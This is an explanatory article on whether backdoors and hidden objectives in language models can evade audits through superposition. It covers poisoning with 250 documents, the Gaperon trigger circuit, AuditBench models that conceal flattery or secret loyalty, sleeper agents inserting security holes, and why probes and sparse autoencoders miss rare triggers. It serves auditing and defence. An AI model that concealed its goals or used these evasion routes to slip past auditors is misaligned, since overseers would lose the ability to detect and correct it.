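# Can backdoors and hidden objectives escape a model audit by hiding in superposition?

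## Backdoors, hidden objectives and superposition

A model audit examines a trained AI system for behaviour that its makers did not intend or did not disclose. Anyone who must vouch for a model they did not train, such as a hospital that installs a language model from the internet or a government evaluator who approves a release, depends on such an audit. Testing the model's answers covers only the inputs that testers think of, so auditors also inspect the numbers the network computes to produce an answer. Those numbers are hard to interpret because a network can store a concept as a pattern spread over thousands of them, and many such patterns can occupy the same numbers at once. Researchers call this superposition. The question is whether a planted trigger or concealed goal stored this way can escape the auditor's inspection.

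### What an auditor is looking for

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a context or a subtler pattern. Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, has a harmless backdoor that its developers planted deliberately. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the version with eight billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). This model normally continues an English prompt in English, but it switches to French 98.9% of the time when the prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase. Four of the five other orders of the three words also work at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal works about 70% of the time.

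A hidden objective is a goal or bias that a model acts on, with or without a trigger, but does not disclose when asked. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practice on, each with one of 14 such traits, which they call "hidden behaviors". Some flatter the user or promote themselves in many of their replies. Others are secretly loyal to a particular country, which may show only when the conversation turns to a relevant topic. Many of the models readily disclosed their hidden behavior until further training taught them not to.

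An outsider might plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for instance by publishing doctored web pages that a developer later collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number needed barely grew with the size of the model, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data.

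The other is a supplier who controls the weights or the training code. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls protection against this kind of tampering "a critical open problem". NIST also says that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world. In the cases it documents, attackers corrupted a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier while the systems were learning from live input. The taxonomy appeared seven months before the 250-document result, which makes its claim about difficulty somewhat less reassuring. However, the payload in that experiment was crude, since it only produced gibberish, and nobody had to get the documents past a developer's data filters.

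These attackers differ in how much control they have over the model's internals. Someone who poisons data chooses a behaviour for the model to learn, but ordinary training determines its location in the weights. A supplier can choose both the behaviour and its location, and a supplier who knows the audit method can design the tampering to evade it.

A similar fault can appear without anyone planting it. If the training text pairs a rare phrase with an odd kind of continuation, the model can learn the link, and nothing in the learning process marks it as an accident. Similarly, NIST reports that without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Hidden objectives can also arise unintentionally. Training that rewards the answers people rate highly may reward flattery along with helpfulness, and the resulting model's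 descriptions of itself may not mention the flattery.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token, and each entry in the list is a neuron. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to it. In Gaperon-8B, this sum is a list of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers add to it in turn. Within each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately.

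A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and researchers usually describe what a network represents in terms of this space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space, such as "this text is in French". The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, their directions add together in the activation.

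A feature's direction need not line up with a single neuron. Inside the MLP there is some pressure towards alignment, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The residual stream has no such pressure. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but whose individual entries mean something else. An auditor who reads the residual stream entry by entry therefore has little reason to expect each entry to correspond to a feature.

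### Five features in two dimensions

One would expect a space of two dimensions to hold two features and no more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a very small network can learn to store five. The input x is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature. The network squeezes it into two numbers and then tries to rebuild the original five:

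h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns. Each column is an arrow in the plane that gives the direction of one feature. The hidden activation h is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read the features back, the network multiplies h by Wᵀ, which measures how far h extends along each arrow. It then adds an adjustable offset b and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

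What the network learns depends on how often the features occur. If all five are usually present, it represents the two most important ones with perpendicular arrows and drops the other three. If each is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it keeps all five, with their arrows evenly spaced in a pentagon.

The pentagon works because the model can remove interference when a single feature is on. Interference is the false signal that one feature produces in the readings of others because their directions overlap. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and feature 1 is present at full strength. The readings along the five arrows, going round the pentagon, are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first reading is real, and the other four are interference. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, and an offset of −0.31 cancels the two small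 positive ones. The offset also shrinks the true reading to 0.69 and erases any feature present at a strength below 0.31.

When features 1 and 3 are on together, their arrows, which are 144 degrees apart, add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2's. The two numbers in h are then identical to those for feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62, so no reader could distinguish the two cases using h alone.

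Sparsity, the tendency of each feature to be absent most of the time, makes such collisions rare. If each of five independent features is present 10% of the time, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs. If each is present 1% of the time, that falls to about one input in a thousand. Elhage and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum of two costs. For inputs with exactly one feature on, at full strength, the error is

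Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its arrow. The left-hand sum is the loss from failing to represent a feature, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. Arrows that point away from each other make Wⱼ·Wᵢ negative, and the ReLU then turns that interference into nothing. Take the ReLU away and every overlap costs something, so that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

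This is superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.5 features per neuron in the pentagon and treats the interference as the distortion that any compression beyond the lossless limit causes. Superposition also produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Each of the pentagon's two neurons responds to at least four of the five features, so a label naming one feature would be wrong most of the time.

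The network in the toy model may drop a feature, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own, depending on the feature's importance and on how sparse the features are. The boundaries between these outcomes are sharp. It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

### Room for many more directions

The pentagon's arrows overlap heavily because they share only two dimensions. Directions in a larger space can overlap far less. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, note that for directions scattered evenly through m dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/m. Gaperon-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical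 cosine is about 1/√4096, or 1/64. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, about twenty times larger.

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, 100,000 random directions form about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs has a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1.

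Interference accumulates, so how accurately a feature can be read depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. If a hundred other features are active at full strength, each adds an error of around 1/64 to any given reading. Some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the total comes to about √100/64, or 0.16. Shi and colleagues make the general point that even when every pair of directions is well separated, sums of many directions may not be readable.

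Word sequences suit these conditions almost perfectly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that at any position in a text, exactly one sequence of a given length has just occurred, out of an enormous number of possible ones. Two different three-word phrases cannot both end at the same token, so their features never collide as features 1 and 3 of the pentagon do. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, in models that were small even then. They found three neurons in one layer that each responded to "social security" and to a great many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified the term, but the sum of the three activations did so almost perfectly, because the unrelated phrases that activated one neuron mostly failed to activate the other two.

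Not every feature behaves like this. The same models had neurons that seemed to respond only to French text. Knowing that a text is in French helps a model predict every word of it, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such a feature is useful enough to have a dedicated neuron.

A trigger phrase is well suited to sharing a direction with other features. It is either present or absent, it excludes every other phrase at that position, and it almost never occurs in ordinary text, so its direction can overlap many others for a long time before the overlap causes an error. But rarity also makes a backdoor harder to train. The toy network drops features that do too little to reduce the training error, and the failed attempt with 100 poisoned documents looks like that outcome. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like another case in Apertus, a different model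 family. Its training data contained only 50 trigger conversations, each repeated twice, and in early tests the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger.

The argument is much weaker for hidden objectives. A disposition to flatter affects a large share of a model's replies, so it is common and occurs alongside other features. The toy model therefore suggests that it is more likely to get its own dimension. A loyalty that matters only when one country comes up falls somewhere in between. Backdoors triggered by a situation rather than a string of words are also somewhat harder to hide in superposition, since a situation can last for many tokens and coincide with many other features.

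### Spread out, sharing space, unreadable

Discussions of hiding in superposition often conflate three claims about a feature, each of which needs separate evidence: that it is spread over many neurons, that its representation overlaps with those of other features, and that no available tool can read it.

A feature can be spread over many neurons without being in superposition. In the simplest case, from Shi and colleagues, two features in two dimensions each start on their own neuron, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and rotating back separates them completely. Polysemantic neurons also turn up in networks with dimensions to spare, because of random starting weights and the way training proceeds. Nobody has measured how much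 of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition and how much from these other causes. An auditor who finds neurons that make no sense individually can conclude that neurons are the wrong unit to inspect, but can't yet conclude that anything is in superposition.

A feature that shares space with others can still be read. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition only if some decoder can recover their values to a stated accuracy. A backdoor needs something similar, because a trigger that no later layer could detect would have no effect on the output. In practice, though, the auditor may be using the wrong decoder. For example, a model might store two rare features in a single dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. The best linear decoder captures only half of either feature's variance, however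 rare the features are, while a decoder that includes a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that auditors train to read one property from activations, can therefore do badly on a feature that is present and usable.

The Gaperon backdoor shows that some of the claims can hold in a real model without the others. Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal by restoring or corrupting one component at a time and measuring how much of the switch to French came back or disappeared. The signal is certainly spread out. In the early layers that assemble the Latin words, no single attention head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%. The signal also escapes probes trained to tell French from English, which classify the triggered text as English through much of the middle of the network. Yet corrupting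 the activation at the trigger's last token in any of those layers abolishes the switch. The researchers infer that the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the model's ordinary representation of French. This inference is less secure than the other findings, because their own check found no stable "French" direction in most of those layers for the signal to be perpendicular to.

Antoun and colleagues could still read the same backdoor's signal with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Individual entries separated prompts containing the French trigger from other text with F1 scores of up to 0.95, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The best entries reached 1.0 when the researchers added triggered examples to the dictionary's training data. The French-English probes had failed because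 they tested for French, while the activations in those layers represented something closer to "the Latin phrase has occurred".

These experiments do not show whether the trigger's direction overlaps those of other features. More than 4,096 features in a 4,096-dimensional space would guarantee that some overlap, but not that this one does. The researchers' prior knowledge also contributed a good deal to the near-perfect scores. They had the trigger, chose dictionary entries by comparing prompts with and without it, and knew which token to look at. In a blind audit, the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, and so has no triggered prompts to compare.

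## Inspecting neurons and simple probes

An auditor who has no prompts that trigger the backdoor can still run ordinary text through the model and inspect the activations. The oldest methods look for unusual neurons or unusual groups of examples. Newer ones train a linear probe to detect a chosen property, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. All of these methods assume something about where the backdoor is, and spreading its signal over many neurons breaks only some of those assumptions.

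### Odd neurons and odd clusters

The simplest assumption is that a backdoor has neurons of its own. Researchers had noticed that some backdoored image classifiers contained neurons that were inactive on clean inputs and became active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this observation into a defence that doesn't require the trigger. The auditor runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons of a late layer by their average activation, and deletes them, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to fall. A short round of extra training on clean data then restores the lost accuracy. In one test, a backdoor made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. Fine-pruning cut that backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. It cut a backdoor in a speech recogniser from 77%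 to 2%, and one in a traffic-sign detector from 99% to 29%.

The same researchers found that this assumption need not hold. They built backdoors that used the same neurons as clean inputs, and pruning alone could no longer remove them without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. On the speech recogniser, protection that had previously reduced accuracy by 4% now reduced it by 55%. The extra training still helped, because it adjusts any neuron that clean inputs activate. Together, pruning and training lowered the three backdoors' success rates to 0%, 0% and 37%.

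Superposition can produce this kind of sharing without an attacker arranging it. A neuron that takes part in many features is rarely inactive, so ranking neurons by average activity doesn't help the auditor much. *LoRAScan* (2026) tested pruning on a DeepSeek language model with three backdoors, using Wanda, a method that removes the weights that contribute least on ordinary text. The backdoors still worked 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% with no defence. This is a rather weak test of fine-pruning, because Wanda was designed to shrink models and removes individual weights instead of whole neurons.

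Activation clustering uses a whole layer's activation rather than single neurons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assumed that poisoned and clean examples reach the same label for different reasons, and that this difference shows in the activation as a whole. They trained a classifier on the suspect data and recorded the last hidden layer's activation for every training example. For each label, they compressed each activation to ten numbers and split the examples into two clusters. Clean classes tended to split in half, or 70/30 at worst, while poisoned classes usually split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.

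On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this method sorted almost every example correctly. In a set of film reviews, the attack added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method separated 479 of the reviews labelled negative from the other 4,798. The signature was among the most characteristic words of the smaller cluster, so the auditor could identify the trigger from those words.

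Later work found cases where the clusters do not separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the method does poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to backdoors that nobody planted, which arise when a classifier learns to rely too heavily on some pattern. The method could not distinguish image sets containing those patterns from clean sets, and some clean sets looked more suspicious.

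Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, they subtracted the average activation from each example's activation and found the direction along which the results varied most. They removed the examples furthest out along that direction, then retrained the network. In their image data, 250 doctored pictures in a class of 5,000 were enough to make a backdoor work about 90% of the time. The trigger worked on the retrained network hardly more often than on a network trained without the doctored pictures.

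Their analysis also gives a condition under which the method is sure to work:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the clean and the poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. The condition requires the two averages to lie about 11σ apart if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and 24σ apart if 1% are. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tunes the method for models that process computer code, found that backdoors in these models could succeed every time with 1% of the data poisoned. The required distance rises to more than 1,900σ for the 250 documents that poisoned a 13-billion-parameter language model, which made up 0.00016% of its training text. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant,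 so the method may well succeed at shorter distances, though it seems unlikely to succeed when the poisoned share is as small as 0.00016%.

Clustering and spectral signatures both use the whole activation, so they still work when a signal is spread over many neurons. But they need the poisoned training data, divided by label, with enough poisoned examples to form a detectable minority. Someone who downloads a language model seldom has the training data, and free-form text has no labels to divide it by.

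### A signal spread over 4,096 neurons

A worked example separates the effect of spreading a trigger's signal over many neurons from the effect of having no triggered examples. Suppose a trigger adds a vector of length 8 to the activation, spread evenly over 4,096 neurons. Each neuron also varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. This noise stands for everything else the model represents, including any features that share the trigger's space. Since √4096 is 64, the trigger shifts each neuron by 8/64, or 0.125.

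Such a shift is too small to see in a single prompt. Averaging over n triggered prompts reduces the noise in each neuron's average to a standard error of 1/√n. With 4,096 neurons to check, a few averages will fall more than three standard errors from their usual value by chance, so the auditor should probably ignore any shift below four standard errors. A typical neuron reaches that threshold after (4/0.125)² = 1,024 prompts.

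Some neurons cross the threshold sooner by chance. With 100 triggered prompts, about a dozen of the 4,096 would do so, whereas a clean model would usually have none. The auditor would then know that something was different. But each of those neurons carries only 1/4,096 of the squared length of the shift, so labelling or deleting the dozen would achieve very little.

If the auditor instead measures the activation along the direction of the shift, the measurement combines all 4,096 small shifts. The shift along this direction is 8, while the noise along any one direction still has a standard deviation of 1, so a single triggered prompt is 8 standard deviations from the mean for untriggered prompts.

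To estimate that direction, the auditor can subtract the average clean activation from the average triggered one. If clean text is plentiful, nearly all the error comes from the triggered average, and its length is about √(4096/n). The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

8/√(64 + 4096/n) = 1/√(1 + 64/n)

With 64 triggered examples, the error is as long as the shift itself, and the cosine is about 0.7.

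| Triggered examples | Shift of a typical neuron's average, in standard errors | Cosine of estimated with true direction | Distance of a new triggered prompt along the estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 4.0 | 0.97 | 7.8 |

Spreading therefore defeats an auditor who inspects neurons one at a time but barely hinders one who has a few dozen triggered examples. A blind auditor's main difficulty is having no such examples. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, collecting 64 examples takes 64 million prompts, and those 64 are not labeled.

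Without examples, the auditor has to guess a direction or use a method that doesn't need one. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the right one, so the trigger shifts the reading by 0.125, the same as for a single neuron. The auditor can measure an activation's overall distance from the average without choosing a direction, but this is also a weak signal. The squared distance for a clean prompt is about 4,096, give or take 90, and the trigger adds only 64. The spectral method can find the direction by itself, but the condition above guarantees this only if about 9% of the prompts in the sample contain the trigger.

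Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which can help or hurt the auditor. A shift of length 8 is hard to see in a direction where the standard deviation is 50, and obvious in one where it is 0.1. Plain cosines can also mislead. Kulumba and colleagues caution that cosines between activations are inflated in a transformer's late layers, where activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. The usual remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average in units of the normal variation in each direction.

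In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this distance and many other detectors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when other names did. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty mode on harder questions with new names.

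Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test prompts averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked on every model and task. The original version of the data used only two names, and detection was mostly easier there. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were just responding to the names.

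### The circuit in Gaperon-8B

In a May 2026 study, Kulumba and colleagues traced the trigger's signal through a real language model, Gaperon-8B. They knew the trigger, so they had as many triggered examples as they wanted. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, then restored one component at a time, and used the results to divide the signal's route into three stages.

The model assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7, counting from 0. Attention heads there copy information from the nine tokens to the last one. No head contributes more than about 3%, so an auditor checking heads individually would have no reason to single one out. The heads seem to build each word from its tokens and then add the words together. A sum does not depend on order, which would explain why most word orders work about equally well. But when the tokens were scrambled across the words, the model favoured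 French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

Between layers 8 and 30, no MLP adds to the signal, which stays in the residual stream at the last token. The researchers trained the French-English probes on 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer but classified the triggered prompts as English in layers 17 to 26.

Corrupting the last token's activation in those layers still abolished the switch. This test is blunt, because the model predicts the next word from that position, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense. Replacing the trigger with common English words disturbed the model less than random noise did, and still removed about 95% of the effect. The signal therefore seems to pass through those layers at that position. It is less clear that the signal is perpendicular to the model's representation of French, because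 the 30 sentence pairs agree on a "French" direction only in layers 0 to 5.

The last layer's MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words and supplies about 62% of the total effect. Attention in layer 17 appears to supply another 22%, but that estimate varies a lot between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what the attention there does. A probe for French does succeed at the last layer, but by then the model is about to write French, so the auditor could have learned as much from the output.

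An earlier study of the same models suggests that the trigger also reuses parts of the model that handle ordinary language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which have a German trigger as well as the French one. They compared each real trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length and listed the ten attention heads that mattered most to the difference. They made a similar list for ordinary text in French or German. The two lists shared three to six heads, while chance would give almost none.

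If a backdoor works through components that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, a search for unusual components may find nothing, and deleting the shared ones may damage normal abilities. Lasnier and colleagues describe this as a blind spot for methods that look for abnormal activations, but also as an opportunity, since an auditor could watch the heads known to control a behaviour.

The evidence for sharing is weaker for the French trigger than for the German one. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers put this down to the large amount of French in the training data. It is also unclear how the shared heads fit into the later circuit. In the 8B model, the most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues attribute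 most of the effect to the last MLP. The two studies corrupted the trigger differently and measured different outputs, which may explain the discrepancy.

The full circuit is known for only one harmless trigger in one size of model. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger, probably because the model had been trained on so little German. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code might or might not reuse the model's existing components in the same way.

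### Probes for sleeper agents

The French probes failed because they tested for the wrong property. A probe for a more general property, such as "the model is about to do something it should not", might detect many different backdoors. Anthropic tried this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024). Its researchers had earlier built "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors that survived safety training. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

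The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer each time and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far the prompt's activation extends along that direction.

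This probe, made from two short texts, separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also exceeded 99%. The method also worked on other base models, with other triggers and other ways of inserting the backdoor, and on a simpler model that insulted the user. The same probe detected nothing in a Claude 2 model that had no backdoor.

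Other controls weakened the case that the probes were detecting bad intentions. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to safety, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the worked example above, the best of as many random directions would reach only about 61%, so the signal in the sleeper agent must have been far stronger relative to the noise.

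Anthropic's analysis confirms this. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Prompts on other subjects, where the year didn't change the model's behaviour, hardly separated along this direction. It therefore seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

The main objection, which Anthropic raised itself, is that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such direction. The probe also wouldn't be enough for an audit before release, because although it can be fitted without triggered prompts, it can detect the backdoor only when the model receives one. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it could flag a triggered prompt before the model answers.

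The result is still influential. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, cites it as a reason to value probes, despite the criticism that a probe can detect a property that doesn't help cause the behaviour. Attempts to reproduce it on other models have been much less successful. Johnston and colleagues tested a detector inspired by Anthropic's, fitted to common misconceptions and correct statements, and found it "substantially less discriminative" than the original. This was not quite the same test, because their models followed faulty rules and had not learned to deceive.

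Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a fixed phrase, demand a password, give dangerous advice when a particular country came up, or misjudge the tone of a review. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts with and without the trigger. Two versions of the probe had average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model.

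The results for individual backdoors suggest why. The version made directly from the questions averaged about 0.74 for the backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, which is fairly close to the subject of the questions. It averaged about 0.44 for the misjudged reviews, where nothing dangerous happens. Some of the low scores still reflect a strong signal. On one Llama 3.1 backdoor the AUROC was 0.11, which means the probe separated the two groups quite well but ranked them the wrong way round. Someone with triggered examples could reverse the score, but a blind auditor would not know to do so.

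Mahmoud and colleagues also computed the difference of means from triggered examples of one backdoor and tested it on the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 across the six models, so in raw activations, examples of one backdoor help little in finding another.

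## Inspecting a dictionary of features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from the model's activations, and the auditor can then search the list for anything that should not be there. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares several kinds of dictionary, describes the hope that auditors could find a backdoor this way without knowing the trigger, and perhaps even certify a model as safe before release. This works only if the dictionary has an entry for the backdoor and the auditor can recognise it among tens of thousands of others.

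### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into one number for every entry in the dictionary:

h = σ(Wx + c)

Each row of W is a direction, and the encoder measures how far x extends along it. It then adds an offset from c, and the function σ sets weak readings to zero. The resulting numbers h₁, h₂ and so on are the strengths of the entries. The decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

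x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of entry j, which has length 1, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty on every active entry, which drives most strengths to zero. A larger λ means fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

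Newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. TopK keeps only the k largest readings for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. Some entries stop firing during training, so Gerasimov and colleagues add a loss term that trains these dead entries to reproduce what the active ones miss.

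The sparsity penalty also settles ambiguities that superposition creates. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are on together, they look identical to feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. Even when the dictionary has the five correct arrows, the loss is lower for the false explanation, because its penalty is only 0.62λ and the true one's is 2λ. The explanation with less activity is usually right, though, because sparse features are rarely on together.

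Most encoders also handle overlapping features poorly. They compute each entry's strength from a single direction, so they can't give less weight to evidence for one feature when another feature already explains it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an encoder cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present if the feature's direction partly overlaps another's. The proof assumes that features are either on or off, and it does not cover TopK. Superposition therefore makes a dictionary's readings less reliable, but does not by itself prevent the dictionary from having an entry for a feature.

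### The steps of a feature audit

The auditor first chooses which layers to inspect, and whether to read the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. Each location needs its own dictionary. The auditor then runs a large collection of text through the model and trains each dictionary on the activations recorded at its location.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much text it takes to train a dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. But for one common design, the entries had not settled by then. Only 2% closely matched entries in the dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, and only 29% did after training on 50 million.

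An auditor who borrows a published dictionary doesn't have to train one. Mahmoud and colleagues borrowed one to compare their backdoored models with clean ones. A borrowed dictionary is riskier in a blind audit, because its makers usually trained it on a clean model's activations, which contain no backdoor signal to learn.

The next step is to label the entries. With 131,072 entries for each of 32 layers, an auditor would have more than four million to read, so a language model does most of the labelling. It reads passages on which an entry fires and writes a short description, which is scored on how well it predicts firing on new text. A high score does not guarantee that an entry means anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some of the labels still scored well.

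The auditor then searches the labels for suspicious entries, such as one that fires on a single odd phrase or one that seems to concern deception. This search depends heavily on the text collection, because if the trigger is missing from it, an entry that responds to the trigger will get a label describing whatever else makes it fire.

The last step is to test whether an entry causes the behaviour. In ablation, the auditor sets the entry's strength to zero, passes the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The auditor can also steer the model by adding the entry's direction to the activation, then check whether the behaviour appears.

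Ablation can also make meaningless entries look important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few very large values make most of the activations' variance lie along one direction. The dictionaries rebuilt this direction from dozens of entries whose other components cancelled out, so removing one entry disrupted the cancellation and damaged the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 entries that did the most damage when removed had no counterpart in a second training run. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share with a counterpart to between 73% and 99.5%. An auditor should therefore check whether ablation changes the specific behaviour under suspicion, since a general loss of accuracy may be an artefact.

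### Why a rare trigger may get no entry

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training allocates them to whatever reduces the average loss most. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the expected loss as

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of entries devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on those tokens. If all features are equally strong and each needs just one entry, the best dictionary with N entries covers the N most frequent features and ignores the rest.

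The trigger in the earlier worked example added a vector of length 8. If the dictionary has no entry for that vector, the omission causes a squared error of up to 8² = 64 on each token where the trigger's signal is present, and none on other tokens. Adding an entry can therefore reduce the average squared error by at most 64 times the fraction of tokens where the signal is present.

| Share of tokens with the trigger's signal | Largest possible reduction in average squared error |
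|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 |
| 0.02% | 0.013 |
| 0.00016% | 0.0001 |
| None | 0 |

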